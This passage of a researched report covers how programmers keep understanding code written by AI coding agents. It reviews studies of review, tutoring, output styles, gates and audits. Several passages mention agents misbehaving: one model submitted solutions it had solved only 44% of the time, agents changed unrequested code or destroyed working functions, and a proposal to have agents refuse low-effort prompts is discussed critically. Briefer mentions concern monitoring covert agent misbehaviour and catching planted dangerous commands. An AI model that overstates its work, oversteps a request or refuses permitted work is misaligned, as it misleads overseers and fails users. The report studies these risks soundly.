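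A tool could force programmers to annotate by requiring at least one comment before the agent continues, but they could easily satisfy it with "looks good" or a request to rename a variable. Requiring a comment on every line would be far too tedious. It might be more reasonable to require comments only on the few decisions that could do the most harm, such as the deadline and the refund, though someone or something would first have to identify them.

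### Clicking on a map of the program

A programmer can also attach a request to part of a diagram instead of to text. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows a project as a graph of at most about eight modules. The modules represent what the software does rather than how its files are arranged, and labelled arrows connect them. On the booking site, "Cancellations" might have an arrow to "Payments". The user can click a module, open one of its features and describe a change, which the agent then makes. Modules blink while the agent works on them, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the next request.

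Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to this interface or to the same one without the graph. The developers had three tasks that built on one another, with 15 minutes for each, to extend a Python program that turns formatted text into web pages. Every developer passed all the tests. They then answered questions about the project. They could still look at it but could no longer instruct the agent.

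The median score on the main questions, which covered the features the developers had just used the agent to build, was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it. Each group earned 44 of a possible 128 points. With eight people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. But it is striking that the developers earned only about a third of the points when they had passed every test and still had the project in front of them.

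The groups did seem to know different things. With the graph, 37 of the 44 points came from questions about how components relate and 7 from questions about where exactly the code is. Without it, the split was 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph helped people understand relationships. However, the graph displays relationships, and people could consult it during the test, so some may have read the answers from the screen. That would still be useful at work, where they would also have the graph, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of learning.

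The clearest difference was in speed. People without the graph took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took 0.4 minutes longer. The graph may have helped people keep track of a project as it grew, but the group was very small and speed was one of many things the researchers measured.

Participants hardly used the graph to direct the agent. They made 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and one person made the other four through the graph. The study is therefore better evidence about looking at a graph than about annotating one. Looking at the graph also didn't ensure that people checked the agent's work. After the 19 requests that updated the graph, participants looked into an affected part nine times before sending another request, and all eight participants admitted that they had accepted at least some changes without really checking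 them.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Comments on pull requests are the most common form of annotation and leave a public record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had human comments.

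These figures look alarming, but the comparison with human-written changes in the same projects is less so:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| Humans only | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |

At least one human commented on about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of other pull requests. The main difference is that people rarely reviewed an agent's work without an AI reviewer also taking part. If Tufano and colleagues' result still holds, the AI's comments may have directed people's attention. The records do not show who commented first, or whether somebody read a change and merged it without commenting.

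In these projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave an AI an instruction, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on human-written ones. Counting comments doesn't measure how carefully people read the code, though. Some instructions require a close reading, but others only pass on an error message. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by simple word patterns, and their category for other human comments includes "thanks" and approvals as well as detailed criticism.

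*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This might mean that reviewers were more critical, that the code was worse, or that agents needed several attempts to follow a comment.

Reviewers say they are more critical of AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests. 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. They put less weight on test coverage when the change was AI-written. If they were still uncertain after the review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one.

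However, labelling code as AI-written may not be enough to produce this caution. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Two smaller experiments with students did find effects, and in one of them students checked code more thoroughly when they knew a language model had written it. Keeping changes simple seems a safer way to help reviewers than relying on a label.

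Time pressure also makes thorough criticism difficult. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said they now review code less thoroughly than they would like more often than before, while 19% said this happens less often. Similarly, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said they met them less often. Apart from AI review, respondents rated self-review before submission as the most helpful remedy. With self-review, the person who asked for the change critiques it first, and that person is most likely to know what it was meant to do.

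Authors also used to learn from review comments. A reviewer who explained why a group means eight people could expect the author to remember it next time. Now the author may paste the comment into an agent instead. In the survey, 62% agreed that reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee, who felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs", had blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later.

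### The missing test of annotation

None of the studies cited here tested whether people who annotate code understand it better than people who don't. For plan review, the closest is Catalan and colleagues' study of four engineers, but it shows only that people can read a plan closely and still know little about the code.

A proper test would give programmers the same agent and the same task, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would have to comment on the plan and the diff, the second would read both for the same length of time without commenting, and the third could approve them with a click. To keep the groups comparable, everyone would end up with the same final code, regardless of any comments.

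The researchers would then hide the code and ask people what it does, scoring the lines they had commented on separately from the rest. They would also plant a fault, such as a wrong refund, far from any comment and see who found it. A second test a month later would show whether any benefit lasted.

The separate scores matter most. If commenting improved understanding of the whole change, teams would have a reason to require it. If it helped only with the lines people had marked, a tool would have to direct reviewers to comment on the lines where a mistake would do the most harm. A reviewer who had left ten comments on the button would still need to look at the refund.

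## What the agent itself should do by default

Teams have to add merge quizzes and explanation gates to an agent that would otherwise just finish the task. The company that makes the agent can instead change its default behavior by training the model differently or giving it standing instructions. This would also reach programmers who would never install a quiz.

### Leaving a few lines for the programmer

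Claude Code has five "output styles", sets of instructions for how the agent should respond throughout a session. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Default is for ordinary software work, Proactive has the agent start immediately and make reasonable assumptions about routine decisions instead of asking, and Concise shortens the agent's replies. The other two, Explanatory and Learning, are for people who want to understand the code.

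Suppose the programmer asks for the cancel button again. In the Default style, the agent writes the button, the deadline check, the refund and the tests, and reports that it has finished. In the Explanatory style, it does the same work but adds short blocks labelled "Insight" to the conversation, with two or three points about its choices or the codebase. For example, it might explain that the deadline check runs on the server because customers can tamper with anything that runs in their browser.

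The Learning style adds the same blocks but leaves some of the code to the user. The agent handles routine work itself. When it reaches a real design decision, such as a business rule that it could implement in several valid ways, it marks a place in the file:

```python
def can_cancel(booking, now):
    # TODO(human): return True if the customer may still cancel
    pass
```

It then tells the programmer what it has built, what she should write and what to consider, such as a booking that starts in exactly 24 hours. After that it waits. The site stores times as plain numbers of hours, so she replaces `pass` with `return booking.start - now >= 24` and tells the agent she is done. It responds with one Insight about her code and continues. Tessl's *Claude Code now lets you customize its communication style* describes a similar exchange about a Battleship game, in which Claude left the user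 to write the function that decides where the computer fires.

She should remember this line better than one she had only read, and having to settle the deadline gives her a reason to open the terms. But the agent chooses which lines to leave for her. If it has already found "24 hours" in the terms, it may write the check itself and leave her something less important, such as what happens when the payment service is down. She also gets no practice with the rest of the change, which is nearly all of it.

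The Learning style needs the programmer to be present, so it suits an afternoon with a new library better than a job the agent works on overnight. On bigger jobs, an agent may also hand parts of the work to subagents. Most of these run on their own instructions, so the style doesn't affect them and they will write their parts in full. Anthropic warns that even in the main conversation, a style is only an instruction and "nothing enforces it". Both styles also produce longer responses, which use more tokens.

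Anthropic's documentation gives no figures on how many people use these styles or how much they learn. Anthropic's summary of the Trio experiment mentions both styles, along with ChatGPT's Study Mode, as designed to foster understanding, but the experiment didn't test any of them. Some participants who asked for explanations along with their code did well on the quiz, which is mildly encouraging for the Explanatory style, but they had chosen to ask. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with an agent got a summary of its work without asking, and still understood their code poorly. People may find the reasons for a choice more interesting than a list of edits, but they can still skip them.

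### A tutor that held back the answers

The main test of telling a model to hold back comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students. According to the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem was very similar to one they had practised.

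The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had their textbook and notes. Others also had a chat window running GPT-4, which was instructed to help them solve the problem. A third group had the same model, but it was also given the correct solution and students' common mistakes, and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Textbook and notes | Ordinary chat | Chat that held back answers |
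|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the researchers' adjusted estimate of the difference.)

The group with the ordinary chat scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 10), or about 0.2 standard deviations, much less than the 0.7 in the Trio experiment. The group whose chat held back answers scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam, with an interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

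Holding back the answers seems to have prevented most of the harm, but it didn't help students learn more. Although they more than doubled their practice scores, they did no better on the exam than classmates who had only a book.

The students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those with the ordinary chat did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the guarded chat thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although they had not.

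The two chats also differed in accuracy. The ordinary chat was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" The guarded version had the solution in its instructions. Students with the ordinary chat might therefore have done worse because its wrong answers misled them, rather than because it did their work for them.

Bastani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking whether students lost more on exam problems whose practice versions the chat often got wrong. Their estimates imply a loss of about 3.5 points, roughly two thirds of the total, even where the chat never made a mistake. This supports their view that students used the chat as a "crutch". But the 95% interval for that estimate runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the harm came from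 wrong answers.

A newer model than GPT-4 would make fewer mistakes in school mathematics and so mislead students less often, but students might also be more tempted to copy its answers.

A more important difference is that a practice problem exists so that the student can learn from it, and nobody needs its answer afterwards. The sports centre needs the cancel button, and an agent that gave only hints would delay it. The teachers had also prepared solutions and listed common mistakes for each problem, which nobody does for a request that a programmer has just typed. An agent could write the solution first and then hide part of it, but it would have to judge for itself whether the solution was right.

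A later mathematics experiment suggests that even a good AI tutor needs to be part of a structured routine. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that AI support after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right. Results on a delayed test were most encouraging when the support was part of a routine in which students practised to mastery, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

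### What developers tell their models about reliance

Anthropic uses a document called *Claude's Constitution* to help train Claude. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. They add that the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

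OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as built around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

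*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to learning. In it, OpenAI says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not anticipate, and that one that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

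Both companies' rules are fairly clear in the extreme cases. If the programmer says she needs the cancel button by noon, the agent should build it. If she says she is trying to learn the date library, the agent should at least offer to leave her some of the work. The hard case, which is probably also the most common, is when she asks for the button without mentioning learning but will wish six months later that she understood how it works.

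Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. The rules also describe what the companies intend better than how their products behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

### Paternalism and later regret

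An agent that quizzes someone who asked for finished code overrides that person's choice about how to spend their time. They may already know the material, plan to throw the code away next week, or prefer to spend the hour learning something else. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that we like people "looking out for us without being paternalistic". Balepur and colleagues accept that short-term productivity can be enough for a personal project built for fun. They note that many novices take on such projects to gain experience, but ask only that agents which also support understanding "should at least be an option".

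But what people do in the moment can conflict with what they think is wise. One student in Balepur and colleagues' study rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". An agent that got this student to look at a few lines would be acting on the student's own judgement. By contrast, an agent trained only on how satisfied users were at the end of a session would probably help them finish quickly and never mention the downside of not reviewing the code.

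Users' later judgement is not a perfect test either. The Turkish students with the ordinary chat had no reason to regret using it, because they didn't know they had learned less. People can look back and reject a way of relying on an agent only if they know how it has affected them. To respect their judgement, an agent would sometimes have to tell them things they hadn't asked about.

The charge of paternalism also applies only when the agent interrupts her for her own good. Asking her to confirm the deadline for groups mainly benefits the customers, who had no say in how carefully she reviewed the code. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". That mostly covers whether she learns the date library, but not whether the site gives people the right refunds. Agents therefore have a stronger case for interrupting people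 about risky decisions than for interrupting to teach them, and asking about a risky decision can also improve the finished work.

### Asking once, guessing or letting the employer decide

The agent could ask at the start of a project whether the user wants finished code, explanations or a share of the coding. Asking takes a few seconds, and Claude Code already saves the chosen style in the project's settings, so the agent would not need to ask again. Asking also fits the constitution's guidance that Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. However, a single setting is crude for a whole project, because the programmer may want to learn about dates and time zones but not about page layout. If she is in a hurry when asked, she may also choose finished code and never revisit the setting.

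Alternatively, the agent could infer what she wants. The revised Model Spec includes guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. If she has asked three times this week how time zones work, the agent could reasonably offer to let her write the next function that uses them. It might be wrong that she wants to learn, because experienced engineers also ask basic questions, sometimes to check the agent's reasoning. She can decline a mistaken offer in a few seconds, but withholding code on a mistaken guess would waste much more of her time, so a guess justifies offering a lesson but not imposing one.

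An employer often knows more than the agent about who will maintain the code and who is still in training. Askell and colleagues allow companies that build on Claude to adjust or restrict its default behaviour. In Claude Code, a company can distribute its own output style through managed settings, and a plugin can apply a style automatically and override the user's choice, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Output styles*. A company could therefore use something like the Learning style for trainees and leave everyone else on the default.

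Employers and programmers don't want exactly the same things. A firm benefits when a programmer understands its booking system, but it may not want to pay for the time she spends learning a date library, because that skill also benefits her next employer. Some firms will prefer the Proactive style for everybody. A trainee who resents the lesson can also paste the `TODO(human)` request into another chatbot. Anthropic recommends a hook rather than a style for anything that has to happen every time, and a company that wanted to enforce a lesson would be close to building an explanation gate.

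### Pushing back on low-effort prompts

Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent could adjust its response to how a person asks. When somebody pastes in the task's requirements, it could nudge them to review their code and rewrite the prompt in technical terms before it goes ahead. Developers would need to build a classifier that recognises low-effort prompts and train the model to refuse them.

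The proposal rests on the finding that students who pasted criteria understood their code less well than those who phrased requests in terms of code, but the two groups overlapped. Of the 27 students with the agent, 25 pasted criteria at least once and nine phrased at least one request in terms of code, so at least seven of those nine did both. Balepur and colleagues also did not test an agent that pushes back.

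Pasting can also be the careful choice. If the programmer had pasted the centre's cancellation terms into her request, the prompt would have included the 48-hour rule for groups. If the agent had then made her rewrite the terms in technical language, she might have typed "reject if the start is under 24 hours away" and reintroduced the mistake. A short prompt isn't a reliable sign of laziness either, since an expert who writes "same rule as for coaching sessions" may have thought about it for a while. A novice may not know the technical terms, so an agent that required them would turn away the person who most needs help.

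When a prompt is vague, the agent would do better to ask about what the prompt leaves open. A question like "Do groups have the same deadline?" makes the programmer think about the deadline rule and gives the agent information it needs. Such questions are easy to justify even to someone with no interest in learning, but the agent can ask them only if it notices that something is missing.

Other defaults require no extra effort from the user. Balepur and colleagues propose training agents to write more readable code, because students with shorter files and fewer comments tended to understand their code better. This would be difficult, since a model rewarded for a readability score may learn to raise the score without making the code clearer. Agents could also follow the request more closely. One student's agent added styling that the task didn't call for, and another student said the agent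 would change unexpected parts of the code or even destroy working functions.

Programmers still have to read the agent's code, even when it is tidier. One student said the agent's comments made it easy to see where new features should go, but "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

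## When the added effort is worth it

An agent that stops to question the programmer uses up some of the time it saved. Such a forcing function adds friction, meaning time, effort and annoyance. Whether a team should accept that friction depends on how much trouble the programmer's understanding will later prevent and how often that trouble arises.

### Minutes, annoyance and preference

Some of the experiments recorded how much longer people took with an interface that made them think:

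| Interface | Time without it | Added time | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck's explanation gate | 48.2 min | 16.4 min (34%) | 72% called it annoying or an obstacle |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 7 min 51 s | 6 min 26 s (82%) | Workload about the same |
| Tracing with explanations | 7 min 51 s | 13 min (166%) | Workload somewhat higher |

In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, people who used AI with VibeCheck's gate still took less time than the group without AI, so the gate used up only part of the time the AI saved.

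Friction doesn't always feel like hard work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who questioned an AI-written plan did not report a significantly higher workload than people who just clicked "Proceed".

Many people would still rather avoid the added effort, even when they know what they are giving up. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used an agent reported weaker understanding but still preferred the agent. The chatbot group, who had to write the code themselves, rated their understanding of it at 4.2 out of 5. For new tasks, though, they rated an agent at 3.9 and the chatbot at 2.7, and they rated switching between the two highest, at 4.1. One of them asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when the AI can build it, which is a fair question about a game that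 nobody will maintain.

### Satisfaction scores and empty answers

A team that tried VibeCheck for a week and then surveyed its programmers would probably remove it. Such a survey misleads, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), because a gate works by blocking the quickest way through a task, so people experience the useful part as an inconvenience. A team that chooses gates by satisfaction will keep the ones that interrupt people least. The programmers would notice the extra 16 minutes on the first day, but might not discover for months that they could no longer repair their app.

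An unpopular gate isn't necessarily effective, though. Students who had to type over generated code scored lower than those who arranged the same code as a puzzle, and some found the typing extremely annoying. Jarmak recommends measuring how many more faults people catch, how much delay and effort the gate adds, and how people behave after they have used it many times.

The last of these matters because people get used to being interrupted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask them to approve a command before the agent runs it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

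Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have mattered to them. But users behave similarly on their own projects, where 62% have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Explanation gates may stay effective longer than gates that require only a click, because typing an explanation takes more thought. But one VibeCheck participant got through with almost empty explanations within a single session. Jarmak warns that repeated use may teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text, but nobody appears to have measured what programmers write after passing through many gates.

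Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may have changed their minds rather than found a mistake, but they evidently don't approve plans by reflex. This suggests asking users fewer questions and focusing those questions on larger decisions.

### How much a later repair must be worth

VibeCheck's results allow a rough calculation of when a gate pays for itself. The gate added 16.4 minutes to each project and raised the share of people who could repair the planted bug by 38.4 percentage points. If every project later met such a bug, the team would spend

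16.4 / 0.384 ≈ 43 minutes

of extra building time for each additional successful repair. The gate would be worth having if a failed repair cost the team more than that.

But every participant in the experiment faced a bug without an agent to fix it. At work, many projects never develop a serious fault, and an agent can fix some of those that occur. If only one project in ten has a fault that the agent can't fix, the team has to put ten projects through the gate for each one that might benefit. The time spent per additional repair then rises to about 7 hours.

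| Projects that meet a fault the agent can't fix | Gate time per additional repair |
|---|---|
| All | 43 min |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 7.1 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 71 hours |

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Programmers still have the benefit when the fault appears. The participants repaired theirs in the same session.
- The gate helps equally with every kind of fault, although its question pointed at the kind that Sankaranarayanan planted.
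- Professionals gain as much as novices did.
- The project is about the size of a small app that people can build with AI in an hour, and has at most one such fault.
- The gate has no other benefits. It doesn't lead anyone to catch a mistake before release or teach them anything they can use elsewhere.
- An hour of building costs as much as an hour of repairing, and annoyance costs nothing.

Most of these assumptions favour the gate, though leaving out its other benefits makes it look worse. Because the experiment was small, the 95% interval for the gain in repairs runs from roughly 12 to 60 points, so the 7-hour estimate could be anywhere from 4.6 to 23 hours. If half of the measured gain came from the hint in the question, the estimate would rise to about 14 hours.

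Whether the gate is worth the added effort depends heavily on what a failed repair costs, which can vary between parts of the same site. Suppose an hour of the programmer's time costs €60, and 7 hours come to about €430. If the sports centre's website refunds too much all weekend because nobody can find the fault, the centre could easily lose more than that. If the photo gallery shows pictures in the wrong order, the centre loses almost nothing.

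Whether the added effort is worth it depends just as much on how good the agent is. Suppose half of all projects develop a serious fault and the agent can repair 80% of those faults. That leaves one project in ten for a person, as above. If a better agent repairs 95%, only one project in forty needs a person, and the effort per additional repair rises to 28 hours, which costs about €1,700. But the faults that a better agent can't repair will probably be harder. They may keep the site down for longer, and the person fixing them will have had less practice.

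### The case against reading the code

If agents continue to improve, the share of faults left for people should keep shrinking. Every few months, agents can complete longer tasks. This is only indirect evidence of how well they repair their own mistakes, but debugging seems unlikely to be an exception.

Other checks can also replace some reading. In the study in which human testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89%. AI-assisted code also doesn't seem to be especially hard to take over. *Everything but the Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Developers who extended existing solutions without AI were about as fast, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developers had used AI. However, the original developers used assistants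 from late 2024, before autonomous agents. The experiment also tested whether the next developer could easily work with the code, rather than whether the original developers understood it.

One mid-sized software company has in effect tried reading less of its code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of its developers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI, though the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much.

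The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company handled the extra reviews mostly with AI, and the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

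The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. If human reviewers had been the main protection against serious faults, reverts would probably have risen once they read less.

### What reverts fail to measure

A team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the whole change is the best fix. If the site mistakenly gives groups a 24-hour cancellation deadline instead of 48 hours, nobody will revert the change until a group cancels late and a member of staff checks the terms. Even then, the team may find it quicker to have an agent correct one line.

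He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes dealt with new faults in AI-written code, which would suggest that quality fell, or with old ones that developers finally had time for, which would suggest that it improved.

Even if the percentage of faulty pull requests stays the same, three times as many pull requests would mean about three times as many faults, and the number of faults is what affects customers. Reverts per developer did rise, by about 1.4 times.

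Above all, a revert rate doesn't measure whether anyone could explain the system or repair it without an agent. Problems with either may take years to appear, and AI wrote most of this company's changes only in the last few months of the study. He and colleagues conclude that the figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the figures don't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

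### Reasons to keep understanding it

People remain responsible for software whether or not they have read it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless". They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They are concerned with companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where a flaw in the research code could end up in a trained model and be hard to detect. They see no reason to accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. A sports centre can reasonably accept weaker evidence that AI review is adequate for most of its website.

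An agent can also be wrong about its own work. In trials that Jarmak describes, one model submitted a solution every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task only 44% of the time. A programmer who understands the code can catch such a mistake, but so can a good independent test, as happened here. Human understanding matters more when nobody has written the right test, for example because the agent misread the centre's terms and based its tests on the same misreading.

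Balepur and colleagues mention outages, confidential work where people can't use AI, handing code to someone else, and catastrophic errors such as a deleted database. A short outage at the AI provider is a weak reason to study code all year, since most work can wait an hour and a company can pay for a second provider. The outage becomes a serious problem when the company's own site fails at the same time.

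For security, there are reasons to use both automatic checks and human review. People were so poor at spotting dangerous commands that an automatic check is clearly the better first defence. But that check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. People may also do better with time to read one important change than they did with a stream of prompts.

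Finally, somebody has to decide what to build next. If the centre wants to charge for late cancellations, whoever decides how should know that groups have a different deadline and that members pay less. An agent can list these rules, but only if someone thinks to ask. Such decisions require knowing what the system does and why, but very little about individual lines of code.

Reviewers may be cutting back on the wrong part of review. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by the time they spent on each. For AI-written changes, understanding the purpose and writing feedback moved down from an average rank of 4.1 to 5.0, and assessing the design also moved down. Running the code and checking that it handles bad input moved up. These are ranks rather than minutes, so reviewers may not be spending less time on understanding the purpose. But software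 can run the code more easily than it can judge whether the change was what the centre wanted.

### Choosing which changes to check

At the company that He and colleagues studied, a gate that took 16.4 minutes per pull request would take up 12 hours of the average developer's month. Even a two-minute quiz per pull request would take an hour and a half a month. Teams that produce this much code need to decide which code is worth the effort.

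**Gating by risk.** He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review. The break-even calculation supports this, because a gate's value depends heavily on how much damage a failure would do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who already works this way, letting Claude Code run without step-by-step approval for all his own coding but checking each review it writes of another person's pull request.

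The evidence that targeted checks work better than checking everything comes mainly from research on catching covert misbehaviour by AI agents. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring software passed suspicious cases to people. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having people check every case. But a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, so a busy system could flag more cases than its reviewers can handle.

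Without guidance, people don't reliably focus on the riskiest changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, AI-assisted pull requests from people who owned little of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. These changes may have been easier, but a newcomer with an agent is also the person most likely to have missed something. A team could list the parts of the site that always need a check, such as refunds and logins. It would also have to check some changes outside those parts to find out whether the list was missing anything.

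The programmer's confidence may matter too. Jarmak cites a study by Barke and colleagues, who watched 20 programmers use AI suggestions. Those who thought they knew what to do checked the suggestions less than those who were still exploring. A gate might therefore help most when a programmer is confident and moving fast, which is also when she will resent it most. This is a guess, because the study predates agents that edit many files.

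Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors sample pieces of work and have the people responsible explain them at short notice, without AI answering for them, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. At least one person would have to understand each important aspect. If nobody did, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until somebody understood it.

A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If people would fail an audit on a quarter of the work, the chance that they pass 17 random audits is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If they would fail on only 5%, the company needs 90 audits to be as sure of finding a failure. Seventeen meetings with three people each would take about 77 working hours, not counting preparation. That might be reasonable for an AI company every three months, but an ordinary team would need something lighter, such as asking one person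 a week to explain a recent change.

A team can use sampling to learn how well it understands its software in general. Sampling will miss most of the individual changes that nobody understands, so it can't replace a check on the refund code. Nobody has piloted the audits yet.

Sampling may also lead people to pay more attention to all of their work, because they might have to explain any part of it. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and others, each with 172 participants. People who relied more on an external aid did better on the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When people had to use the aid but knew that a test was coming, the loss almost disappeared. If programmers respond in the same way, an occasional unannounced question could achieve some of what a gate does with a fraction of the effort.

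**Regular work without AI.** Coding by hand for one morning every two weeks would take about 5% of a programmer's working time. It is the only policy here that directly addresses skill erosion, but no study cited here has tested whether that much practice is enough. Jarmak recommends setting aside practice time for the people who will have to handle rare failures. They would probably benefit more from repairing a planted fault in a copy of the site than from writing another form by hand, since they will need to make repairs in an emergency.

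**Understanding the design but not every line** is the policy that takes the least effort to apply to a large change, because a plan or a map of the system is much shorter than the code. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that they take this kind of review seriously. But the engineers whom Catalan and colleagues observed mostly read the agent's plan closely and still knew little about the resulting script. Knowing the design would help the programmer see that groups need their own deadline and that cancellations trigger refunds, but not that the code refunds the list price instead of what the member paid. To catch that error, someone has to read the line or write a test with a discounted booking.
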